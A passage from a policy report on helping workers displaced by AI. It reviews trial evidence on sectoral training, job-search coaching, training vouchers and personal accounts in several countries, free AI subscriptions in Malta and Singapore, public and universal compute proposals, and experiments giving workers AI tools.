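However, people in the other two groups could still pay for a course with student grants or their own money, and many did, so the third group received only somewhat more training. Trainees also earn less while they study, and 30 months may be too short for a long course to pay off. The result is good evidence that offering the usual training money to more people adds little, but it does not show that every course is useless.

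Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done much better. They work with employers to decide what to teach, screen applicants, combine technical training with practical support, and help graduates find jobs in that industry. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) review the randomised trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* and find that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training. Participants earned more mainly because they entered better-paying industries and occupations, and only partly because more of them had jobs.

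One of these trials, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people at four training providers. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra et al., 2016) reports that it raised second-year earnings by an average of about $1,900, or 14%. The gain was about 26% at Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for information technology jobs, but another New York provider had no clear effect. Results under the same model therefore depend a good deal on who runs the programme and which jobs it prepares people for.

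These results are harder to apply to everyone because the providers turned away applicants whose basic skills or motivation seemed too weak. The trials therefore measured how much the programmes helped people who had passed this screening. Someone who reads poorly might gain less from the same course, or might need a basic skills course first.

AI could also change which industries are worth training for. Per Scholas graduates often start in computer support, where AI can now answer many routine questions, so a trial that began today might find a smaller earnings gain. A training provider that talks regularly with employers should hear quickly when they stop hiring for a particular job, while an approved list of courses can take years to reflect the change.

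### Help with the job search

Job-search help costs far less than training, and recent trials have tested it on a large scale. Rhode Island requires some unemployment insurance claimants to meet a job coach under the federally funded Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment programme. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports a trial with 23,549 claimants between February 2022 and September 2023. Each week the state picked about 150 new claimants at random and wrote to tell them to arrange a meeting within 18 days or risk losing their benefits.

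At the meeting, usually held online, the coach checked that the person was eligible, assessed their skills, helped with their CV and discussed which industries were hiring. Participants brought a record of 30 days of job search to a second meeting. People who received the letter drew benefits for 1.99 fewer weeks than other claimants, who averaged 17.3 weeks. Their employment rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, and their annual wages were $1,153 (3.5%) higher.

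The gain in wages appears only after a statistical adjustment. Without it, the two groups' wages differ by just $29 a year. The state had a fixed number of places each week, so a larger share of claimants received the letter in weeks with few claims, and people who claimed in those weeks went on to earn less whether or not they received it. Comparing people only with others from the same week removes this distortion. The adjustment is sound because the state selected people at random within each week, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from $166 to $2,141.

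The programme saved the state $2.64 for each dollar spent. On average, each person selected drew $676 less in benefits in the year of the claim, which saved about $7.9 million in total against spending of $2.99 million. The programme cost about $256 per person, roughly a tenth of the average cost of a WIOA training voucher.

The coaching probably got people back to work sooner without finding them better jobs. Li and colleagues calculate that two extra weeks of work at the average wage would pay about $1,265, slightly more than the whole estimated gain. Coaching may not explain all of the effect, since 31% of the people selected never attended the meeting. Some of them may have found a job faster, or reported one sooner, because the letter put their benefits at risk.

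de Groot and van der Klaauw (2026), in *A randomized experiment on improving job search skills of older unemployed workers*, tested a more intensive programme in the Netherlands with about 50,000 people. It taught older job seekers to find openings through friends, relatives and former colleagues. Participation raised the share who left unemployment benefits by 4.4 percentage points. It cut benefit payments by about €715 per person, for a cost of €470, and participants made up for the lost benefits with higher earnings. They also changed how they searched in the ways the course had taught, which suggests that the teaching itself made a difference. Results varied with the trainer and with the other people in the group.

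These results are useful for older workers, who have less time to recover the cost of a long course. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65% among people in their early twenties to 47% among those aged 60 to 64. By contrast, older workers had the largest wage gains in an exploratory analysis of the Rhode Island trial. A 60-year-old clerk might do better with a few weeks of good job-search help than with a year of classroom training.

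Job-search help does not work everywhere. Li and colleagues note that an earlier version of the programme had no measurable effect in North Dakota, and that another trial raised earnings in Washington, D.C., but not in Florida. Job-search help also cannot qualify anyone for a licensed occupation. If every invoice clerk in a city is looking for the same kind of job, teaching them all to search harder will mostly change who gets the few remaining jobs.

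### Courses in AI for job seekers

There is little evidence that AI courses lead to better work, though they may seem an obvious choice for someone who has lost a job to AI. *(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026), a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, describes workers who take online courses and bootcamps hoping to get a start in the industry. Many find only short-term, badly paid and unsteady jobs. Others want to learn but cannot find the time. Akanegbu has also written a report on the limits of workforce training for Black workers in Atlanta.

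The brief does not compare these workers with similar people who took no course, so it cannot show whether the courses helped a little or not at all. It does show how a well-taught course can still fail. A certificate in using chatbots is of little use if local employers are not hiring for jobs that require it, or if they prefer to teach AI to their existing staff. According to the New York Fed's business surveys, many firms that adopt AI are retraining their own workers, so an unemployed person with a new certificate may be competing with employees who already know the business.

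There is little or no randomised evidence on AI courses for unemployed people. The 29% lower gain that Hyman and colleagues found in 2025 was for people aiming for occupations with high AI exposure. Most of those occupations existed long before chatbots, and a course in bookkeeping could count as training for one. The figure is therefore a reason for caution about moving from one exposed office job to another, but it does not show what a course in using AI is worth.

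The value of an AI course probably depends on the work it goes with. A freelance translator already has the languages and some clients, so a few days learning to check machine translations efficiently could help her take on more orders, even if each order pays less. An unemployed cashier would have no translation work to apply the same course to, so a job centre would do better to train the cashier for an occupation that is hiring, including the AI skills its employers use.

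The clerk could, for example, train as a medical secretary, a job in which many tasks suit AI but few people use it yet. She would first need to learn medical terms, billing rules and how a clinic runs. Practising with AI on invented patient records might give her an advantage over other applicants if the clinic had an approved tool or planned to buy one. But medical secretaries are highly exposed to AI, so before she enrols, the job centre should ask local clinics whether they expect to hire more secretaries or replace some current ones.

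## Paying for training through vouchers and personal accounts

A government can pay for training by buying places from a college and assigning people to them, or by giving people money for training and letting them decide where to spend it. The United States has mainly given people the money since Congress passed the Workforce Investment Act in 1998.

### Vouchers and personal accounts

A training voucher is public money that a person can spend on a course, usually from an approved list. In the United States, job centres open voucher accounts called Individual Training Accounts under WIOA. Deming, Gable and colleagues (2023) explain in *Navigating Public Job Training* that a counsellor first helps the jobseeker write an employment plan, and that the provider receives the money when the jobseeker enrols. Despite the name, the account doesn't accumulate money, and only people who visit a job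 centre can get one.

Personal training accounts give workers their own training budget before they need it. French workers gain training rights from the day they enter the labour market until they retire, according to France compétences' *Le compte personnel de formation* (2026). Most employees receive €500 a year, up to a limit of €5,000. They keep the money if they lose or change their job, and can buy a course online without asking a caseworker. *Individualising training access schemes* describes the French account as the only one in the world in which rights accumulate over time.

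The main argument for vouchers and personal accounts is that people know their own circumstances. An official may not know that a clerk can only attend in the mornings, or that she hated her last office job. Letting people choose should also make training providers compete for students. Germany introduced vouchers in 2003 partly because politicians worried that local employment offices had become too close to the training firms they used.

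A personal account also lets workers train without their employer's approval. This matters because few shops will pay for a course that helps their staff leave retail, and a care home that still uses paper forms is unlikely to send its staff to learn about AI.

These arguments assume that people can tell good courses from bad ones, that those who need training most will use the money, and that providers will not raise their prices or cheat.

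### Choosing from 75,000 American courses

Jacobs and Canedy estimate that the American programme issues about 200,000 vouchers a year for $500 million, or roughly $2,500 each. Deming and colleagues give a lower average of $1,854 per trainee for 2019. Local caps are usually between $5,000 and $10,000, but some areas pay as little as $1,000. The industry-specific programmes that did well in randomised trials cost between $8,000 and $35,000 per person.

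Voucher holders across the country can choose from 75,442 programmes at more than 7,000 providers. The typical programme lasts 32 weeks, but a quarter last 12 weeks or less and a quarter last 64 weeks or more. A federal website is supposed to help people compare programmes' results. In the version that Deming and colleagues downloaded in 2021, more than 95% of programmes had no earnings figures, and at least 75% had no figures for completion or employment. Some of those gaps may have closed since then.

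Results are missing partly because there are so many programmes to choose from. The average programme enrols only about three voucher holders a year, and the website hides results for groups of fewer than ten to protect students' privacy. Three students bring in only about $6,000, which gives a good provider little reason to join the list or compete for voucher holders.

Deming and colleagues found that about 10,000 programmes on the list prepare people for occupations the government expects to shrink, including typists, data entry keyers and legal secretaries. The clerk who lost her job to invoice software could therefore use her voucher to train for another job that software is taking over.

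### A trial of strict counselling and free choice

If courses are hard to compare, counsellors might help people choose better. Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano (2011), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Individual Training Accounts*, tested this with 7,920 people in eight areas who qualified for training between December 2001 and March 2004. Each person had an equal chance of getting any of three sets of rules. The award sizes in the table come from *Individual Training Accounts*, a summary by Mathematica, the research firm that ran the trial.

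| | Structured Choice | Guided Choice | Maximum Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Compulsory and intensive | Compulsory but lighter | Only on request |
| Counsellor can refuse a course | Yes | No | No |
| Average cap on the award | $7,625, tailored to the person | $3,500, fixed | $3,500, fixed |
| Average award | $4,625 | $2,861 | $2,888 |
| Started training | 73% | 71% | Over 75% |
| Completed a course | 62% | 58% | 64% |
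| Later worked in the occupation they trained for | About a third | About a quarter | About a quarter |

Six to eight years later, people under Structured Choice earned about $7,200 a quarter, over $500 more than people under Guided Choice. Earnings under Maximum Choice did not differ significantly from those of either of the other groups. People in all three groups had a job about four-fifths of the time, so the gain came from better-paid work.

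Counsellors under Structured Choice were supposed to steer people towards courses with high returns and refuse poor ones, but they mostly let people take the courses they wanted. They thought people would work harder on a course they had chosen themselves, and they did not trust their own information about the job market. The gain therefore doesn't show that strict counselling works. Perez-Johnson and colleagues attribute it mainly to the larger awards, which put more expensive courses within reach, though they could not rule out that the counselling also helped.

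Free choice did no obvious harm. People under Maximum Choice trained for much the same occupations as everyone else, although only 4% of them asked for counselling. Compulsory counselling sessions put some people off taking up a voucher, with 59% doing so under Guided Choice compared with 66% under Maximum Choice. But everyone had received about five hours of help before the trial began, so the result does not show how people would choose without any help.

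Perez-Johnson and colleagues estimate that moving from Guided to Structured Choice would benefit society by about $46,600 per person. The earnings data come from a survey that 69% of the people contacted answered, and the estimate assumes the extra earnings last until age 62. The case for larger awards does not depend on the gains lasting that long, because the change cost about $1,200 per person and a gain of $500 a quarter exceeds that within a year. The trial cannot show whether a voucher is better than no voucher, because everyone in it could have one.

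### Germany's vouchers for unemployed people

Researchers in Germany compared people who received a training voucher with people who did not. The caseworker writes the aim, content and maximum length of the training on the voucher. The jobseeker then has three months to find a provider within commuting distance, and the caseworker may not recommend one. German jobseekers therefore choose where to train, but American jobseekers also choose what to train for.

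Doerr, Fitzenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Employment and Earnings Effects of Awarding Training Vouchers in Germany*, studied 50,796 people who received a voucher in 2003 or 2004, 83% of whom used it, and a comparison group of 82,397 other unemployed people. The researchers compared people who had been unemployed for the same number of months, and allowed for their health, education and previous seven years of work. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences missing from the records could still affect the results.

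Four years after receiving a voucher, holders earned no more on average than similar people without one, and were only one or two percentage points more likely to have a job. For most of that time they were worse off, because people on a course earn less and spend less time looking for work. An earlier German study had found that employment rose by about seven percentage points after only 18 months. Doerr and colleagues think that estimate was too high because its comparison group left out some people who had found work before the training started.

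The effects varied widely by education and type of course. After four years, voucher holders with no vocational qualification were nearly six percentage points more likely to have a job than similar people without a voucher, and earned about €160 a month more. University graduates with a voucher were still worse off than similar graduates without one. Long courses that led to a full vocational qualification reduced monthly earnings by more than €600 at the worst point, but had raised them by more than €100 by the end of the study.

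The rules for awarding vouchers probably lowered the average gain. Officials had told caseworkers to give vouchers only to people with at least a 70% chance of finding work after the course. Many of these people would soon have found a job anyway, and the course only delayed them.

### Switzerland's vouchers for the general public

Offering vouchers to everyone avoids selection by caseworkers, but people still decide for themselves whether to use them. In January 2006, the Swiss government posted vouchers to 2,437 randomly chosen adults aged 20 to 60, with or without a job. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 Swiss francs, and recipients could spend them on almost any course that started by July. Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011) report in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market* that only 18.4% of recipients used them. Most chose job-related, language or computer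 courses, which lasted 42 hours on average.

The vouchers raised the share of people who took a course at their own expense by about 12 percentage points. Roughly a third of the people who used a voucher would probably have paid for a course anyway. The vouchers also seem to have replaced some training that employers would have paid for, according to a summary of the published version on Woessmann's *Adult education* page.

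A year later, Schwerdt and colleagues found no significant effect on pay or employment. They could rule out an average pay rise of more than about 1% among all voucher recipients. But only about one recipient in nine took a course because of the voucher, so a gain of up to 9% for those people would still fit the data. The result is stronger evidence against sending vouchers to everyone than against the courses themselves.

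People with more education were more likely to use the voucher, but people whose highest qualification was vocational seemed to gain more from it. This difference in gains fell just short of statistical significance, though the German results also suggest larger gains for people without qualifications. Offering half the recipients free counselling made no measurable difference.

### What French workers buy with their accounts

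France has run its account on a far larger scale. In 2025, users started 1.34 million courses, which cost €2.38 billion, or about €1,777 per course, according to Caisse des Dépôts (2025), the public financial institution that manages the account. About 12% of users were under 25 and 11% were over 55.

The account now reaches more people with little education. According to Caisse des Dépôts' *Le Compte personnel de formation*, people with few or no qualifications made up 9% of users in 2015 to 2019 and 18% in 2020 to 2024, after an online service began letting people buy courses directly. The number of courses roughly tripled between the two periods. Unlike the Swiss, who received an unexpected letter, French workers have had years to get used to having an account. In a survey of users by Dares (2025), the French labour ministry's statistics office, 76% had planned to use their account from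 when they began looking for a course.

Most of this training has little to do with AI. Transport and warehousing made up 40% of the courses in 2025, and lessons for an ordinary car licence were among the most popular purchases, costing an average of €1,410 for 26 hours. Some people may need a licence to reach a better job, especially in the countryside. But many people would have learned to drive anyway, and France no longer funds lessons for people who already hold another type of licence.

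Since May 2024, users have generally had to pay part of the cost. France compétences reports that users in 2024 were more often young, male and well qualified than in 2023. The charge may have discouraged people with less money, although other rules changed in the same year. The government's 2026 budget bill proposed a charge of €150 per course and a €1,500 limit on what the account would pay. Neuder, a member of parliament, warned in a question to the labour minister, *CPF : Pour une gestion paritaire et un échelonnement du reste à charge*, that workers would have to top up many courses from their own savings or give them up.

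### Higher prices and fraud

When the government pays, a provider can raise its price without losing many customers. *Who Profits from Training Subsidies?* tests this with a French reform of 2019 that cut the hourly subsidy by different amounts in different industries. How a subsidy divides between buyers and sellers depends on their elasticities, which measure how strongly the amount they buy or sell responds to the price. In a competitive market, the division is roughly:

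Provider's share = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The researchers found that the supply of training was 15% to 50% less elastic than demand. If demand elasticity is 1, supply elasticity is between 0.5 and 0.85, and providers keep 54% to 67% of the subsidy. Students gain only about €33 to €46 of every €100 through lower prices. In slides on the same research, Corazza and colleagues (2021) reported that the subsidy did little to increase the amount of training and that some providers seemed to be making excess profits.

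Fraudsters used France's simplified system to trick workers into spending their training credit on courses that did not exist, according to The Connexion's *French training fund deemed success despite scams*. France banned unsolicited sales calls and messages about the training accounts in December 2022.

Fraud ended a similar scheme in England. The government launched Individual Learning Accounts in 2000 and offered the first million account holders £150 each towards a course and discounts on later ones. About 2.6 million people opened accounts, far more than planned. Almost any firm could register as a provider, and some claimed money for courses that nobody took. Ministers shut the scheme in November 2001, after learning that someone was offering to sell account details. Officials later estimated that fraud and abuse had cost up to £97 million.

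The English and French cases have the same cause. A government that wants many providers and quick payment has less time to check each firm, and a customer who isn't spending their own money may not complain. American vouchers carry less of this risk because a counsellor has to approve each person and the centre pays the provider, but that also makes them slower and harder to get.

### Singapore's credit and training allowance

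Singapore pays towards living costs as well as fees. Every citizen aged 40 or over gets S$4,000 in training credit, according to *Equipping Workers Throughout Life*, part of the country's 2025 budget speech. Since March 2025, people who take selected full-time courses can also claim an allowance of up to S$3,000 a month for up to 24 months. The allowance is half the person's recent average pay, so only someone who earned at least S$6,000 a month gets the full amount.

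Workers who study part-time keep their wages and can claim a fixed S$300 a month under an extension that the government planned for early 2026. Low-paid workers can get similar support from the age of 30. A separate scheme pays people who have lost their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they train or look for work.

The full-time allowance is unusual because it can go to someone who resigns to study. The budget speech describes an office administrator taking a part-time diploma, but gives no figures on whether users go on to earn more. The scheme is therefore a useful model of what to fund, but it does not yet show that the funding works.

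### What six months of study costs the shop worker

The shop worker who wants to change occupations earns $600 a week and has found a 26-week full-time course. He usually works evenings and weekends, when his partner can look after their child, but the classes are on weekdays. The amounts in this example are invented and ignore tax.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Course fee | $5,000 |
| Lost wages, 26 weeks at $600 | $15,600 |
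| Extra childcare, 26 weeks at $150 | $3,900 |
| Total | $24,500 |

The fee is only a fifth of the total, so a $2,500 voucher that pays half the fee still leaves him with $22,000 to cover, more than eight months' wages. The next table adds other kinds of help, including an allowance of half his pay, as in Singapore.

| Help | Amount paid | Left for him to find |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 voucher | $2,500 | $22,000 |
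| Voucher for the whole fee | $5,000 | $19,500 |
| $2,500 voucher and allowance | $10,300 | $14,200 |
| Whole fee and allowance | $12,800 | $11,700 |
| Whole fee, allowance and childcare | $16,700 | $7,800 |

The allowance helps him three times as much as doubling the voucher would, but even the most generous package leaves him $7,800 short. Jacobs suggests in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that such costs are hardest on people who still have a job but could lose it, and that a payment may not be enough for people with little savings. Single parents, who cannot rely on a partner for childcare, are over-represented among American trainees.

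Part-time study would cost him much less. If he took the same course over a year of evenings and kept his wages, he might pay $7,600, made up of the $5,000 fee and $2,600 for childcare. The voucher would reduce that to $5,100, and an allowance of $300 a month would reduce it further to $1,500. But he would be studying after work for a year, and his employer could change his shifts at any time. Only about 7% of WIOA training is entirely online, according to Jacobs, so he would probably have to attend in person.

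The full-time allowance is expensive for the government too. Paying $7,800 to each of 200,000 trainees would cost about $1.6 billion a year, three times what the United States now spends on the vouchers themselves.

### Which design rules have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for larger awards, because the American trial was randomised and followed people for at least six years. Some politicians have supported larger awards. An earlier bipartisan version of A Stronger Workforce for America Act would have given eligible displaced workers $5,000 each, according to a summary by the House Education and the Workforce Committee. A later bill with the same title passed that committee by 19 votes to 14 in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (2026) reports. But the trial raised awards for only a few thousand people, and the French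 research suggests that if every award rose, providers would keep part of the increase. A job centre should therefore pay more for courses that cost more to teach, but not for the same course.

The evidence also favours giving priority to people with few qualifications, who gained most in Germany and probably in Switzerland. Reserving vouchers for the applicants most likely to find work does the opposite. England's experience supports checking providers before they receive any money, though nobody has run a trial of this. A whole scheme there had to close because it lacked such checks.

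A living allowance may also help, but this is less certain. The shop worker cannot afford to study full-time without one, but an allowance could also attract people who would have trained anyway, or encourage them to choose longer courses than they need. A government could test whether the allowance helps by offering it to a random half of the low-paid workers who apply for a voucher, then comparing how many people in the two groups finish their course and what they earn afterwards.

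It is also unclear whether money should go first to people without a job. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, thinks vouchers for unemployed people might be better value than vouchers for low-skilled people in work, partly because they would displace less training by employers. It recommends a trial to check this. Limiting vouchers to unemployed people would exclude the shop worker and the care worker, even though their employers offer no training to displace.

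The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act*, a July 2026 bill, would expand Individual Training Accounts and use labour market indicators to decide who qualifies, so workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs to AI. However, indicators for a whole area or occupation could miss the closure of a single office. The bill would also pay for better data on what happens to workers. States could start by combining the results of small courses that teach the same occupation at the same college, which would give workers some earnings figures to compare without revealing any one student's earnings.

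## Providing AI tools and computing power

A worker who finishes a course in using AI needs a tool to practise with, and some governments have started to pay for one. Other public schemes give researchers time on powerful computers. Some proposals would give everyone a personal share of computing power, or compute. These measures provide different things to different people, though they are often grouped together as "access to AI".

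| Type | What people receive | Who it is for | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscription | An account with a finished tool such as ChatGPT | The general public | Malta, Singapore |
| Public compute | Time on powerful computers to build, test or run AI models | Mainly researchers, with some room for non-profits and small firms | United States, European Union |
| Universal basic compute | A regular personal allowance of compute | Everyone | Nowhere yet |

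A free subscription would probably help the shop worker most, because he wants to change occupation and could practise at home with the tools that office employers use. The clerk could do the same while she looks for work. The freelance translator would save the price of an account she may already pay for, but her clients would still have their own accounts. The care worker could learn with a personal account, but he should not type residents' medical details into it, so he would still write his notes by hand.

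None of the four builds AI models, so public compute would not help them directly. A university might use it to develop software that drafts care records, and the care worker could get that software some years later. A personal allowance of compute might benefit all four if they were allowed to sell it.

### Malta's free year of ChatGPT or Copilot

Malta launched its AI for Everyone programme on 16 May 2026. Residents aged 14 and over can take a free online course of about two hours, in Maltese or English. Those who finish it get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, or of Microsoft 365 Personal with the Copilot assistant, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). The course's three parts cover the basics of AI, its everyday uses and its use in learning. Applicants need an active electronic identity account, according to the official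 service page, *AI for All*.

More than 29,000 people started the course in the first seven weeks, and 15,839 of them finished it and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). The latest figures, from a parliamentary answer on 3 November, are about 50,000 applicants and 32,000 people who finished, as reported in Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Completions have slowed from about 2,300 a week in the first seven weeks to fewer than 1,000 a week since.

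OpenAI (2026) announced the deal as a way to bring ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens. So far, the people who have finished the course equal less than 6% of the population. Malta has about 574,000 residents, and a year of ChatGPT Plus costs about €240 at list price, so the most the programme could cost for one year is roughly:

574,000 residents × €240 = €138 million

This is an upper limit for residents, since it includes children under 14 and assumes that everyone finishes the course. Covering the 32,000 people who have finished would cost about €7.7 million at the same price. The contract price may be much lower, because a supplier has good reason to offer a discount to a government that brings it thousands of new users. Malta's economy minister has refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI, saying it contains commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it to an opposition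 member of parliament in confidence.

Even at list price, a subscription costs about a seventh as much as the average course bought through France's training accounts in 2025. But its value depends on what the person would have used without it. Most chatbots have a free version, so many people gain only the difference between the free and paid versions, and someone who already had a paid account just saves €240.

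The Maltese totals do not show how many of the 32,000 had used AI before, or what jobs they do. If people with more education are more likely to take part, as they were with Switzerland's training vouchers, the subscriptions may go mostly to office workers who already had some AI tools. Adding questions about occupation and previous AI use to the enrolment form would show whether this is happening, at almost no cost.

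### Singapore's six months of premium tools

Singapore began a similar scheme on 16 September 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* that citizens aged 18 and over who attend one of more than 200 selected AI courses get six months of a premium AI tool. The choices include ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro, Manus AI, Microsoft 365 Personal and a six-tool package from the telecoms company Singtel. About 30 training providers run the courses.

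The manpower minister, Tan See Leng, defended the course requirement, saying it directs the money to people who are more serious about using AI, according to Petir's *PAP MPs call for an AI transition with no jobless growth*, an article on the ruling party's website. Malaysia has also promised free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people, but only those aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

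Requiring a course also has drawbacks. A shop worker with irregular shifts may not be able to attend, and would then miss out on the tool too. Many who qualify might have taken the course anyway. More than 105,000 people took state-supported AI courses in 2025, before the free subscriptions existed, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026).

Singapore does not appear to have published take-up figures yet. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026), Singapore will judge the scheme by how many subscriptions are taken up, how people use the tools, and whether they keep using them during the six months and beyond. The ministry may also survey users about their confidence and how capable they feel of applying AI at work.

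These measures would show whether people use the subscriptions, but not whether the subscriptions improve their pay or job prospects. Even daily users in the Danish study had no measurable gain in pay. Continued use is still worth tracking, because a worker who stops using the tool in the second week is unlikely to gain much from it.

Of 8,000 people in Singapore who completed a career transition course in information and communications technology between June 2022 and March 2025, 44% found a new role or job within six months, according to the Ministry of Education's *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026). The ministry has not tracked their wages, because many things besides the courses can affect them, and it generally does not track job placement after shorter courses. Comparing participants' wages with those of similar people who had to wait for a place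 would deal with much of that problem, but the government would first have to collect the wage data.

### Public compute for researchers and small firms

Building or testing a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few universities or charities can afford. Public compute schemes give them time on shared machines. The best-known American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It combines government supercomputers with computing credits donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. According to *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025), researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and some small businesses can apply.

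The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the National Science Foundation is making the resource permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. The foundation has awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre for it, according to Bruch (2026). The centre will run the online portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers.

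Nagar and Eaves calculated in 2025 that the pilot's capacity equalled roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they thought was too little for researchers alone. A resource of that size could not provide everyday AI tools to a whole workforce, and it was not designed to.

Europe's scheme, EuroHPC, lets researchers from universities, public bodies and industry apply for free time on a network of supercomputers, though companies must agree to publish the results. The scheme has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and a newer programme of "AI Factories" focuses more on start-ups and industry. This support might therefore help a small firm that develops software for care homes, but it would not help a care home buy that software.

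California's version, CalCompute, does not exist yet. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 53, provided for a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The state then left the project out of its budget. An independent group formed the consortium with the state agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Its researchers are working out which institutions have computing capacity, which need it and which workforce programmes could use it.

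People disagree about who should use CalCompute. In November 2026 the agency recommended a publicly owned resource that would let independent researchers test advanced AI systems for safety risks. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports this but considers it a small part of what communities need. He wants universities, non-profits and community organisations to have access too. Testing an advanced model can take a great deal of compute, so a small cluster could not serve all these groups well. The state would have to set priorities before it bought chips.

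### Universal basic compute

Yue Zhu proposed in *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (2023) that everyone in the world get a free allowance of computing power, along with up-to-date models and data. The allowance would be easy to use but limited to AI research and development. The plan is therefore closer to a worldwide version of NAIRR than to a welfare benefit, and a translator or care worker would have little use for it.

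Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wondered on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. It would work somewhat like a benefit, giving everyone a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research.

Neither proposal specifies how much each person would get or who would pay. If AI companies sold $800 billion of compute a year and governments set aside a tenth of it for the public, each of the world's 8 billion people would get $10 worth a year. A rich country acting alone could give its own citizens more, but it would have to buy or tax the compute first.

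The unit used to measure the allowance also matters. An allowance of a fixed amount of computing would lose its resale value as computing became cheaper. A fixed share of all AI compute would keep up with the industry's growth, but its value would be hard to predict. People given Altman's slice of a particular model may want to switch to a newer model or one from another company.

The main objection is that cash is more useful. Suppose the clerk receives compute that sells for $20 a month. If she would have bought it anyway, $20 in cash leaves her just as well off. If she is behind on her rent, cash is better, because she would have to find a buyer for the compute and might get less than $20. The allowance also needs a market, rules against fraud and a way for people without technical skills to use it, all of which cost money.

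If compute becomes scarce, a guaranteed share of it has an advantage over cash. Companies might buy most of the supply, and a fixed payment would then buy less and less, while a guaranteed share would still give each person the same proportion. A government might also prefer compute because it wants people to try AI, just as it may pay for school meals instead of giving parents money. These are reasonable arguments for a small trial, but they are not enough to justify replacing cash with compute for people who have lost their income. If people mainly sold their compute, the scheme would be a complicated way of paying out some of the profits from AI, and giving people stock in AI companies would do that more directly.

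### Experiments that gave people AI tools

The best evidence that access to AI can narrow gaps between workers comes from short experiments. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Guillermo Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave more than 1,000 adults with different levels of education the same business problem to solve online, and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. Without the assistant, the more educated participants scored about 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated, a moderate gap. The assistant improved both groups' scores and narrowed the gap to about 0.14, roughly a quarter of its former size.

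This supports the case for free tools, because the people least likely to have AI at work were the ones it helped most. But the experiment measured scores on one office-style task, not earnings, and some workers, such as cleaners, do no such tasks in their jobs. The experiment also does not show how employers would respond if workers with different qualifications began producing similar reports. Employers might promote more people without degrees, or they might pay less for the reports.

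A longer experiment in Kenya had a less equal result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small business owners and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI adviser they could message on their phones. On average, the adviser did not change their business results. Owners who were already doing well improved by at least 15%, while struggling owners did nearly 10% worse, possibly because they asked for help with harder problems.

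The two studies measured different things. Cruces and colleagues set a clear problem and scored the answer immediately, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, judge the advice and act on it. The translator is in a similar position. AI can help her with a document, but it may give her poor advice on what to charge, and she might not notice until she has lost a client.

In large firms, access to AI tools changes individual habits more easily than shared ones. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied about 7,000 office workers, half of whom received an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Over six months, workers with access spent about 1.3 fewer hours a week on email on average, and regular users saved more. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can start drafting emails with AI on their own, but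 they need their colleagues' agreement to cut meetings. A government-funded subscription has the same limit, since one employee cannot use it to reorganise a workplace.

### AI help with finding a job

People without a job could use a free AI tool to apply for one. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an early experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Those offered automatic help with the writing in their CVs were 8% more likely to find work. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, so the help does not seem to have misled them.

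Later evidence from Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers, is more mixed. The site introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) that access to the tool made letters fit the job advertisement more closely and raised applicants' chances of hearing back. The letters of previously weaker writers improved most.

But well-written letters became less useful to employers. Before the tool arrived, a good letter suggested that the applicant had read the advertisement carefully and could write. Afterwards, the link between how well a letter matched the advertisement and whether the employer replied weakened by about half, even though only a minority of applications used the tool. Employers paid more attention to past reviews, which newcomers do not have.

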